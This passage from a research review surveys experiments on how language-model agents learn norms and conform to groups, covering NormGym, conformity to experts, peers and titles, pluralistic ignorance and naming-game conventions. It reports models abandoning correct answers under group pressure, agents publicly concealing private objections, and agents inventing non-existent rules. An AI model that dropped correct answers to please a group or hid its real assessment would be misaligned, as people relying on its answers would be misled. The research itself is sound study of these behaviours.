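Suppose an agent comes across a ripe apple on someone else's land. In this example, which uses invented numbers, taking the apple is worth 2 and walking on is worth 0. If there is no rule against taking other people's apples, the agent walks on only 12% of the time. If there is a rule, and breaking it reduces the value by 4, taking the apple is worth −2 and the agent walks on 88% of the time. Each time a learner sees someone walk on, the odds that the rule exists therefore rise by a factor of about 7.4. A learner that starts with a probability of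 5% would reach 95% after three such observations.

If there had been no apple, walking on would have been equally likely with or without the rule, so the learner would have learned nothing. Acceptable behaviour is informative when it involves giving something up. Hadfield and colleagues likewise advise looking for tempting acts that people avoid.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the learner in a world where agents collect apples, clean a river and pay the cleaner. Three experienced agents followed five norms, which the learner had to identify from 68 possibilities. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, although nobody was punished. Earlier agents that learned by trial and error, such as those of Köster and colleagues, needed millions of steps.

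The learner was much worse at rejecting rules that didn't exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For instance, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. The river never got that dirty, because someone always cleaned it first. The learner also often missed the farmers' duty to pay the cleaner, which was hard to fulfil because they had to chase the cleaner around.

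Sanctions would help with some of these errors. Oldenburg and Tan note that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it. An unpunished violation is evidence against the norm, but only if someone commits one. Nobody moved beside a very dirty river, so even perfect enforcement would not have exposed that false rule. Sol had much better evidence against its false rule, since others broke it 173 times.

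The comparison is unfair to the language models in other respects. Oldenburg and Tan's learner has a complete list of candidate rules and a good model of what everyone wants, whereas a newcomer in NormGym has to come up with the rule on its own and infer the others' goals from a picture. A combined system could have a language model propose candidate rules and a program score them, much as Sarkar and colleagues' module scored chieftains.

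### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to train normative competence into a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. A separate version of the model trained on each family and faced new norms from the same family, which is an easier test than an entirely new kind of norm. They compared four kinds of exercise:

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Task success on held-out norms | Joint success on held-out norms |
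|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permissible action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Judge another agent's move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

The models got much better at the exercises but only slightly better at joining a group. The best result, 13.7%, is 7 successes in 51 tests. Each norm has three tests with the same frozen belief, so those successes could come from as few as three norms.

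Part of the improvement came from the model getting better at reaching its goals, but not all of it, since training on actions alone raised task success almost as much and produced only one joint success. Practice at judging other agents may have helped when combined with practice at acting. It added nothing on its own, but that version was at a disadvantage because it had not first studied examples of successful visits, as the versions that practised acting or picking from a list had.

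After training, the models still barely changed their beliefs in response to other agents' behaviour. The exercises did little to encourage such changes, because none rewarded the written belief that the newcomer has to keep up to date in NormGym. In the closest exercise, the model picked a norm from a list, so it didn't have to think of the norm itself. A larger model might also benefit more, because Qwen3-VL-4B reached its goals so rarely before training that it would have failed most tests even with perfect knowledge of the norm.

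### Habits that did not mislead the newcomer

NormGym also tests whether an agent copies unenforced habits along with the norm, as newcomers often did in the debate experiment. For eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test, Li and colleagues gave all the background agents an extra habit. For some norms everyone left through the same door, and for others everyone paused after each move. Nobody received an X for breaking these habits. Sol still passed every test on six of the eight norms.

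Sol scored lower on the two norms that forbade a particular door. For one of them, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. Li and colleagues report that Sol never identified the habit itself as the norm, but this interpretation comes fairly close to doing so.

An obvious explanation for the better result is that Sol is much stronger than the models Wynn and colleagues used to infer norms in the debate. The sanctions are also clearer, because an X marks a particular agent at a particular moment, while "No response" could refer to anything in a message. Neither experiment varied the model and the sanctions separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

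The test was also easier because it used only eight norms on which Sol already had perfect scores, whereas Sol had passed only 44% of the café tests overall. Newcomers are more likely to mistake a habit for a norm when they haven't worked out the norm, as in much of the debate experiment. But choosing only perfect scores also makes a later drop in score more likely, even without any habit. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all six tests of a norm 53% of the time, and would then have a 47% chance of failing at least one if it took them again. Repeating the eight norms without the habits would have shown whether the habits caused the two drops.

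Every background agent in NormGym had the habit, whereas in the debate the habits belonged to individual members. This should make NormGym's habits more tempting to copy, since children copy a useless action most when everyone performs it. But NormGym's habits were also harder to copy. Pausing after every move roughly doubles the length of a trip, while adding a star to a message takes almost no effort. And where the habit was a shared exit, the newcomer's task already specified which door to use, so it would have failed if it had copied a different choice.

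The most important difference may be in the scoring. Wynn and colleagues counted every message in which the newcomer copied a habit. Only violations and unfinished tasks lower the joint success score, so a newcomer that copied the pauses would still get a perfect score if it finished within the 100-step limit. Sol's results therefore show that the habits rarely stopped it from following the norm, but it may still have copied them.

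The written beliefs suggest that strong models pick up rules that don't exist, even when nobody plants a misleading habit. Li and colleagues split each model's final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43% of Opus 5's rules had no basis in the norm. Opus 5 once correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such caution can make sense given the rewards. If there is a 5% chance of losing 20 points for crossing an area, the expected loss is 1 point, the same as for taking ten extra steps. A newcomer should therefore take a detour that adds fewer than ten steps, even if it thinks the rule is probably imaginary.

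## Experiments that vary who endorses a norm or an answer

In the village, debate and NormGym experiments, a group enforces its norm with criticism, silence or a red X. Other researchers omit sanctions and vary only who supports a rule or an answer, such as a majority, an expert, a manager or members of the model's own group. The group is often a few lines of text in the prompt, so researchers can test many models cheaply. But nobody in these experiments has the kind of authority a chieftain had in the orchard experiment, where neighbours punished disobedience.

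### Conforming to be accepted and conforming to be right

People go along with a group for different reasons. An employee who praises the film that everyone else at lunch liked may just want to be accepted. A tourist who picks the busiest restaurant assumes the locals know which one is good. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction in 1955, and researchers now call the employee's behaviour normative conformity and the tourist's informational conformity. Privacy helps to tell them apart, because the employee might give a different opinion in an anonymous survey, while the tourist would choose the busy restaurant even if nobody was watching.

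Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six models this way. They told each model that it was at a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that everyone it had asked preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see its vote. The other people's opinions were the same in both versions, so any extra conformity in the public vote can't come from having learned more about the fruit.

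Four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this but conformed much more when the vote would also count towards its performance review. It apparently treated agreement as something the reviewers would reward, although this wasn't in the prompt. To test informational conformity, Bito and colleagues told the models that the other people had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five models then conformed more.

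Each rate comes from 120 votes, but the votes are far from independent because most of the models ran at settings that make them give almost the same answer every time. Bito and colleagues also found that making the vote public and making the others better informed changed the early layers of one model in different directions. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms, but differences in the prompts' wording could by themselves have caused this effect.

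Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested how often a model changes its answer when a new one is suggested, depending on whether it was certain of the original. They first asked each question 50 or 100 times and counted the model as certain if its answer never varied. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it was certain and 21.9% when it was uncertain. Guo and colleagues liken switching despite certainty to normative conformity. The comparison is doubtful, because even a confident model could treat a suggestion as evidence that it had made a mistake.

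An expert's opinion is evidence about what is right, whereas a manager may expect compliance even when wrong. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better, and gave one agent a title. They conclude that titles of expertise, such as specialist, have more influence than titles of rank, such as judge or foreman.

Their results support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1. On one set of texts, the untitled GPT-4o agent's agreement with the titled agent's opening view rose by about 2 percentage points with titles of rank and 8 with titles of expertise. With DeepSeek R1, it rose by about 10 points with either kind of title. Part of the influence also came from titled agents conforming less. When neither GPT-4o agent had a title, the second speaker's opening view matched the first speaker's 91% of the time. A titled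 second speaker usually matched it between 54% and 74% of the time, and the untitled agent then moved towards the titled one.

### Groups that object in private

Yashwanth YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, varied how strongly a norm was endorsed. The study is about pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each believes the others support it. A standard example is students who dislike heavy drinking but assume their classmates enjoy it.

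The benchmark has 100 scenarios, ten in each of ten areas such as work, climate policy and friendship. In each scenario, somebody endorses a policy at one of five levels:

1. A few people mention it casually.
2. An informal poll or some vocal supporters favour it.
3. A respected figure supports it publicly.
4. A board or committee adopts it.
5. A chief executive, a government or another top authority mandates it.

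In one level 3 scenario, the president of a homeowners' association backs a plan to phase out petrol-powered leaf blowers. Each scenario has 20 agents. The prompts for 16 of them include private reasons to oppose the policy, a statement that most people seem to support it, and an instruction to share their thoughts "while fitting in". The other four do support the policy and have instructions to say so.

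YS first asks the agents privately what they think. The agents then hold two rounds of group discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. A program scores each public statement from −1 (strong opposition) to +1 (strong support) by looking for supportive and critical words. An agent with private objections counts as conforming if its public score is 0 or higher.

Between 64% and 94% of these agents conformed, depending on the model. Conformity was 88% at level 1, where a few people had mentioned the policy casually, and 80% at level 2. It was between these figures at the other levels, with no upward trend. YS concludes that agents respond to the presence of a stated norm, not to the strength of the authority behind it.

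After the discussion, one more agent says that it has serious concerns and asks whether it is really the only one. Opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for every model except GPT-4o:

| Model | Conformity with the full prompt | Conformity without the two prompts to conform | Scenarios in which dissent spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 53.3% | 14% |
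| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 89.3% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 69.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 66.1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 70.1% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 83.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 52.4% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 91.6% | 0% |

A stronger hint from the dissenter sometimes helped dissent spread. When the dissenter said that several people had privately told it they agreed, dissent spread in 47% of the Llama scenarios, up from 9%. When it said that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposition, which matched the actual share of objectors in the group, the figure was only 36%. Dissent never spread in the Kimi scenarios.

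The table's middle column comes from a test of whether the agents were just following instructions. YS removed the goal of fitting in and the claim that most people supported the policy. Average conformity fell from about 85% to 72%, mostly because of removing the goal. YS takes the remaining 72% as proof that conformity emerges from the discussion. But the prompt still described the endorsement, and four agents still had instructions to speak in favour. Llama's rate fell by 40 points, so the instructions strongly affected that model.

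YS also tried groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents, keeping the share of objectors at 80%. Conformity was 65%, 60%, 55% and 61%, again with no trend. This test used only 30 scenarios and one model, GPT-4o-mini, which was the least conformist. If each round still had eight speakers, agents in a group of 40 also heard no more opinions than those in a group of 10.

### Why a mandate might look no stronger than a casual remark

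The five levels differed significantly when YS pooled all 800 runs (p = 0.005), but not in order of authority. YS attributes this to the large sample and notes that six of the eight models showed no significant difference on their own. The difference may also come from the scenarios. Each level had its own 20, so a level with more workplace policies that are awkward to oppose would score higher regardless of who endorsed them.

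Twenty scenarios per level are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose conformity typically varies by 15 points from one scenario to another. The difference between the averages of two levels then has a standard error of

√(15² ÷ 20 + 15² ÷ 20) ≈ 4.7 points

and chance could easily hide or create a difference of 9 points. Using the same policy at all five levels would have removed most of this noise.

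The endorsement levels may also have exerted similar pressure. YS wrote ten scenarios by hand and had GPT-5.4 write the other 90, with instructions that the endorsement must make dissent "socially costly" at every level. This requirement makes even the casual remarks less casual. The endorsement is also only described in text, and nobody in the discussion can fire or fine an agent. An agent instructed to fit in with a group that seems to favour a policy has little reason to respond differently if the chief executive proposed it rather than a neighbour. Conformity was also already at 88% for casual remarks, so a mandate could raise it by at most 12 percentage points.

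Another difficulty is that the scorer counts neutral statements as conformity. In the leaf-blower scenario, the private objection is that the goal is understandable but the timetable is too fast and will raise costs. An agent that said this in public might use none of the critical words on the list, such as "oppose" or "harmful". It would then count as conforming even though it was being honest. YS could measure how often this happens by running the same scorer on the agents' private statements. If 30% of those statements scored 0 or more, for example, a public conformity rate of 85% would indicate much less concealment than it seems to.

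YS compared the scorer with human judgements for GPT-4o-mini, and they agreed 82% of the time. People classed 70.1% of the agents as conforming and the scorer classed 57.8%, so the scorer underestimates conformity for this model. If both figures cover the same cases, the scorer classed agents as opposing when people classed them as conforming in about 15% of cases, and the reverse in about 3%. Errors at these rates would shrink a real 10-point difference between two levels to about 7 points, which would make an effect of authority harder to detect but wouldn't erase a large one.

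The experiment therefore provides good evidence that describing a more powerful endorser doesn't greatly increase conformity among agents that already have strong reasons to conform. It provides little evidence about agents that are free to object or endorsers who can punish.

### Experts, team leaders and fellow group members

The source has a clearer effect in experiments where answers are right or wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models. Each group had one to nine members, who always agreed, and every type of group was right half the time.

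When nine members were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer this often:

| Type of question | Experts | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. Some answers that match a wrong group don't reflect its influence, because a model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong by itself will give the same answer as the group. The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without any group, so other language models added only about 5 percentage points, and experts about 25.

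Bajaj and Tiganj also had one person and one language model disagree. On the reading questions, the tested models changed only about 7% of their answers when the prompt called the person an expert, and 91% of those changes were towards the person's answer. When the prompt called the person a friend, 40% of the changes were towards the person's answer.

Titles of rank had much less effect in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026). Four small open models each answered a multiple-choice question, read the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. When three peers were right and three gave different wrong answers, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.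 One reason may be that the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

Calling one of the peers a "team leader" or "research director" had much less effect than whether the peers were unanimous. It raised the share of correct answers that were abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6% when the peers were split, and from 62.9% to 65.0% when they were all wrong.

In a further test, between one and five of the six peers had titles and backed one answer, while the rest backed another. Going from one titled peer to five increased switching to their answer by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the titles, but the number of peers backing that answer also rose from one to five. Isolating the effect of the titles would require repeating the test with the same splits and no titles.

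In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) varied group membership instead of status. In one version, they told each of 12 open models that it belonged to Group Blue and showed it seven peers, from either Group Blue or Group Green, who all gave the same wrong answer. Other versions contrasted AI systems with people, or one family of models with another.

Averaged over all three versions, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group, 16.7% when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6% when the peers belonged to the other group. People showed the same pattern far more strongly in a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, with rates of 32%, 58% and 8%.

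A group's colour doesn't indicate whether its answers are accurate, so this result is hard to explain as informational conformity. The models may treat shared membership as a reason to agree, or they may have learned from accounts of famous psychology experiments how people assigned to groups are expected to behave. When the models were asked to reason step by step, conformity in the condition without group labels fell to 6.7%, and most of the group effect disappeared. Models that reason before answering may therefore be less susceptible to this kind of influence.

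Soffer and colleagues also labelled the peers as "safety-aligned" or not, without giving the model itself a label. Conformity was 19.6% when the peers had the label and 6.2% when they didn't. The models may have treated the label as a general sign of reliability, even though being safe doesn't make anyone better at judging the length of a line, one of the tasks.

### How much influence remains when nobody is speaking

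When six peers all say "the answer is B", a model could change its answer because six speakers agree or because it has seen the same answer six times. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separates these two effects by keeping the repeated answer and deleting the speakers.

They tested six small open models on the same pool of questions that Qu and colleagues had used. After a model answered, they inserted some text and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer:

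| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned | Difference from the version with no speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | – |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | – |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% | 0 |
| The same answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% | −9.1 points |
| The same answer from six named people chatting | 66.8% | +0.3 points |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | +12.9 points |

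A study that compared only the expert panel with the request to double-check would attribute a 69-point difference to the experts. About 56 of those points remain when nobody is speaking. The calculation that Hu and Qu recommend is

effect of the source = rate with the source − rate with the same text and no source

They also recommend reporting the rate for a plain request to reconsider, since models change some answers without any new information.

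The effect depends on the repeated answer being one of the available options. When the text named an option that didn't exist, the models abandoned only 15.2% of their correct answers. Rewording each line made almost no difference, so repeating the exact words isn't necessary. The word "expert" did little by itself. On questions where the models were less than 90% confident, it added 1.9 points, while introducing the experts as a panel of professors added another 8.8.

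Removing the speaker may not remove all authority, because models learn to rely on the text in their prompts and may treat an unattributed line as coming from the user or a reliable document. In a smaller test, two of the models abandoned 97% of their correct answers after bare assertions, but 52% when the same text was labeled an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu's subtraction therefore measures what a named speaker adds to the authority the text already has. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a similar problem with conflicting instructions, where changing an instruction's source usually changes its position in the conversation, chat role and label together.

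Subtracting the rate without a speaker can also underestimate a source's influence when that rate is close to 100%. The expert panel added 29.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 68.6%, but only 3.6 for Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 91.8% and could have risen by at most 8.2. The difference between the two models may be due more to how far each rate could rise than to how strongly the panel influenced each model.

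This problem affects some of the other studies more than others. Bajaj and Tiganj's comparison of experts with other language models holds the answer fixed and changes only the source, so the effect of the answer mostly cancels out. The same is true of Soffer and colleagues' comparison of Group Blue with Group Green, and of Bito and colleagues' comparison of public and secret votes. But the 47-point rise that Qu and colleagues found with unanimous wrong peers is probably due largely to the repeated answer, because Hu and Qu found that answers were abandoned at about the same rate with six named people as with none.

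In the pluralistic-ignorance benchmark, the equivalent control would be a sixth level at which the prompt states the policy but nobody endorses it. If conformity stayed near 85%, endorsement would have no effect at any level. If conformity dropped to 40%, even a casual endorsement would have a large effect, although stronger endorsements added nothing further.

### Whether the studies conflict

YS found no increase in conformity with stronger authority, while Bajaj and Tiganj found that experts had more than twice the influence of friends on factual questions. These results are compatible. An answer is more likely to be right if nine experts endorse it, but a chief executive's order to return to the office doesn't make the policy any better for an employee with a long commute. The order therefore gives an agent with private objections no reason to change its mind. The agent might comply to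 avoid trouble, but in the benchmark it has that motive at every level of authority.

YS's scale also combines different kinds of influence. The two lowest levels involve peers, the middle one a respected person, and the top two formal power. There is little reason to expect influence to rise steadily along the scale, especially if models respond more to peers than to titles, as Qu and colleagues found. The small effect they found for organisational titles is roughly what we would expect from YS's result.

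On moral questions, Bajaj and Tiganj found a gap of 25 points between the influence of experts and that of other language models. If experts mattered only because they know more facts, this gap should be small. The models may treat some people as experts on ethics, or they may defer to anyone called an "expert", whatever the field. Comparing how much a plumber's and a moral philosopher's endorsements of the same judgement sway the models would help to distinguish these explanations.

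A direct test of rank against expertise would use the same policy throughout and change only who endorses it, including a version with no endorser. Researchers would drop the instruction to fit in and ask the agents what they would do and whether they think the policy is right. Rank should mainly affect what the agents would do, while expertise should mainly affect whether they think the policy is right.

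Of these studies, another of Bito and colleagues' fruit votes comes closest to the orchard's kind of authority. The model reads a record of past meetings in which a member called agent_57 speaks first, the others agree one after another, and agent_57's proposal wins. Four of the six models then conformed more to agent_57 than to someone who did not appear in the record. Agent_57 has followers but no title or credentials, and nobody in the record punishes those who vote the other way.

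However, the models did not reliably identify the source of this influence. When the record mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, three of the six models became more likely to agree with a stranger in a green shirt than with one in yellow.

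## Conventions that form without an authority, and the effect of population size

In the orchard, population size meant the number of villagers that one newcomer could observe, and only the newcomer was learning. It can also mean the number of agents learning from one another. Such a group has no chieftain or established members, so it starts with no norm to discover and the agents have to form one themselves. Adding more agents could make this easier, harder or just more predictable.

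### The naming game

Researchers usually study how conventions form without an authority by having agents play the naming game. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a fixed pool without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's choice and adds the meeting to a memory that holds only its last few meetings. Agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees. The prompt doesn't mention a group and describes only a game between Player 1 and Player 2, so an agent that has met five different partners sees a history that seems to involve only one.

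Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 agents, a pool of ten letters and a memory of five meetings. They also measured how Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, responds to short histories when the only words are Q and M. It nearly always repeats a word that has just matched, and after a mismatch in its first meeting it nearly always switches to its partner's word. In this invented run, four agents open at random and then make whichever choice those measurements make most likely:

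| Round | One pair | The other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Q, Ben M: no match | Cleo M, Dev M: match |
| 2 | Ana M, Cleo M: match | Ben Q, Dev M: no match |
| 3 | Ana M, Ben M: match | Cleo M, Dev Q: no match |

After their first meeting, Ana and Ben each switch to the other's word. This works for Ana, who meets Cleo next, but Ben meets Dev, who is still using M. Ben then goes back to M, while Dev tries Q. By the end of round 3, Dev is the only one using Q and has just lost points for it, so the group will probably settle on M. M got ahead without anyone proposing it, only because Cleo and Dev both happened to start with it.

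Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and groups of agents running on each one settled on a shared letter, though groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as smaller ones, relative to their size. The shared letter is a convention, but it is debatable whether it is also a norm, because the agents in this game don't punish each other.

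### A preference that appears only after agents have met

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all are equally useful. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Sometimes the cause is obvious, as when agents can choose from the whole alphabet. Most of them open with A, and the group always settles on A. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M over Q, even though the model opened with M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference.

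The cause is how the model responds to its history. An agent that played M and heard Q, then switched to Q and heard M, plays M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history are swapped, the agent plays Q only 45.1% of the time, though it would do so 84.8% of the time if the model treated the two letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories of two meetings, the probability of playing M is 56.3%. Agents then hear, match on and repeat M more often than Q, so its small lead grows.

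Flint Ashery and colleagues describe such agents as individually unbiased, but this is true only when the agents' memories are empty. A researcher could find the asymmetry without running a group, by testing a single agent with a range of invented histories. Predicting how much a group would magnify it would be harder.

They also tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. Every ordinary agent began with a memory full of successful meetings that used one word, while the committed agents always used the other. The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which word they promoted. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the weaker word abandoned it without any committed agents.

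The thresholds are not fully comparable across models, because agents in the group of 48 had a memory of three meetings instead of five. For most models, the experimenters also allowed only 30 rounds for the change, so a smaller minority might have succeeded eventually. Still, the stubborn agents changed the convention just by refusing to adapt, without holding a title or announcing a rule. Their partners lost points until they adapted.

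### Whether the models already knew how the game ends

Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the agents may be reproducing results from their training data. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that play would converge on a single choice.

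In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked answered that it was playing against one opponent. Sticking with the first letter that matches is a good strategy against one opponent, but it would prevent a larger group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. Knowing that such games converge also doesn't help an agent work out which letter to choose.

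The reply is convincing about collective bias, which the models could hardly have learned about in training, but less convincing about convergence. Agents that follow a few simple rules also reach agreement in older mathematical versions of the naming game. To converge, a language model therefore needs to do little more than repeat what worked and copy its partner after a failure, and it could have learned both habits in training.

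Barrie and Törnberg also object that the software makes an agent discard all its other words after a match, which would make agreement almost automatic. In a follow-up experiment, agents forget only their oldest meeting and still nearly always agree, which largely answers this objection.

### Why large groups become predictable

In that follow-up, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of agents from two upwards. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, such as "straight" and "gay". As groups grew, one word in each pair won more and more often. GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" is typical:

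| Number of agents | Share of agreeing groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above some threshold size, a group that reaches agreement always settles on the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White".

Large groups are predictable for much the same reason that large opinion polls are: chance differences between individuals mostly cancel out. Suppose each agent has a 51% chance of using one word. The other word would have a majority by chance about 46% of the time in a group of 25, but only about 2% of the time in a group of 10,000. In a small group, a chance majority can quickly fill everyone's memory and become permanent.

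The outcome can therefore be predicted from the model's own preferences, but this requires knowing them after every possible history, because the model's first choice doesn't always match the outcome. Single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly identical initial preferences, but QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

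Flint and colleagues use those preferences to calculate what an infinitely large group would do. If x_k is the share of agents that currently have history k, it changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term accounts for agents whose history stops being k, and the double sum for those whose history becomes k. The equation contains no randomness, and every group starts with empty memories, so a given model and word pair always produce the same result.

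In some cases, agreement on the losing word would also be stable, but the group never reaches it from an empty start. For two word pairs, large Llama groups often stayed divided because, according to the calculation, neither form of agreement was clearly stable.

### What it means for a large group to choose

Most of these populations never ran as language models. With two words, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings has

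1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible histories. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word after every one of them. Simulated agents then drew their choices from this table, which made very large groups cheap to run. Quadir, who wrote the university's account of the study, gives the largest size as a million agents.

The shortcut is reasonable for this game because the history is the only information an agent has. Its results also closely matched those from groups that queried the model. It would work less well if agents could talk freely, since there would be far too many histories to list. In a smaller test with short spoken justifications, larger groups again became more predictable, but Flint and colleagues have not tested whether groups that talk also reverse their members' preferences.

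The shortcut also makes it harder to claim that a large group chose its convention, because everything that determines the outcome is in the table before any agents meet. The meetings can still lead to a word that no agent initially preferred, but a second group of the same size would end up with the same word. Ten such groups therefore provide little more evidence than one about how societies form conventions. In a small group, the winning word also depends on what happens in the meetings, which is mostly luck.

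All the agents in a group are copies of one model, and any agent can meet any other. Flint and colleagues suggest testing more realistic networks and groups of different models next.

### When more agents make agreement harder

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* found almost the opposite kind of threshold. In this 2024 study, agents saw the opinions of their peers, and groups above a critical size could no longer agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives the formula for an agent's probability of adopting the majority opinion:

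P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here, m is the majority's lead, which is 0.2 when the group is split 60–40, and β is how strongly the majority attracts the agent. If β is 1.9, agents adopt the opinion of a 60% majority about 68% of the time, so the majority grows. If β is 0.8, they adopt it 58% of the time, so the majority shrinks. Groups stop agreeing when they grow past a critical size, at which β falls below 1. This size was larger for models with better language skills, and for the most advanced ones it exceeded the typical size of informal human groups.

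*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the critical size to a limit on perception, in that models may judge proportions less accurately when they are shown more opinions. This explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also explain why the naming game has no critical size, since an agent there sees at most five meetings however large the group is.

People, too, find some kinds of coordination harder in larger groups. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared models with human groups from a 2011 experiment. Each player privately submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much. These are the average numbers of rounds that groups needed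 when they knew the size of the error, with the models reasoning step by step:

| Players | 2–3 | 4–7 | 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Games ended after 15 rounds, and Maini and colleagues counted each unsolved game as taking 15 rounds, so the table understates the difficulty large groups had. There were also only four groups of 10 or more.

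DeepSeek did about as well as people, but the models generally behaved differently. If the total was 20 too low, human groups typically added about 15, while groups of models added about 28 and overshot the target. Some people, but no models, kept the same number for a whole game and let the others make the corrections. The share of people who did this rose from 4% in the smallest groups to 19% in the largest. People also got faster over successive games, but most models did not.

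This doesn't conflict with the naming game results. Copying helps in the naming game because everyone has to do the same thing, but in the number game the group of 17 will overshoot if every player responds to the error in the same way. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether human naming games also become predictable above some size.

### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

Real groups also differ from these because people deal mostly with a few neighbours and colleagues. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in eight different networks. Every agent had exactly three neighbours and played the naming game only with them. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and often tight clusters.

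Longer memories made coordination worse. An agent with a long memory takes longer to give up a word that its neighbours have abandoned. In decentralised networks, pairs matched 99.6% of the time by the end when agents remembered two meetings, but 85.2% when they remembered ten. The decline was smaller in centralised networks, from 94.2% to 89.1%.

A group can have a high match rate while split between two conventions. Sixteen agents with three neighbours each have 24 links between them. Suppose half the agents always use Q, the other half always use M, and only two links connect the halves. Linked pairs would then match 92% of the time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found this kind of division, with more competing words surviving in centralised networks than in decentralised ones at every memory length. Agents that connected different parts of a network matched less often than the rest, because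 their neighbours used different words.

Memory had opposite effects on how long the two kinds of network took to settle:

| Meetings remembered | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks |
|---|---|---|
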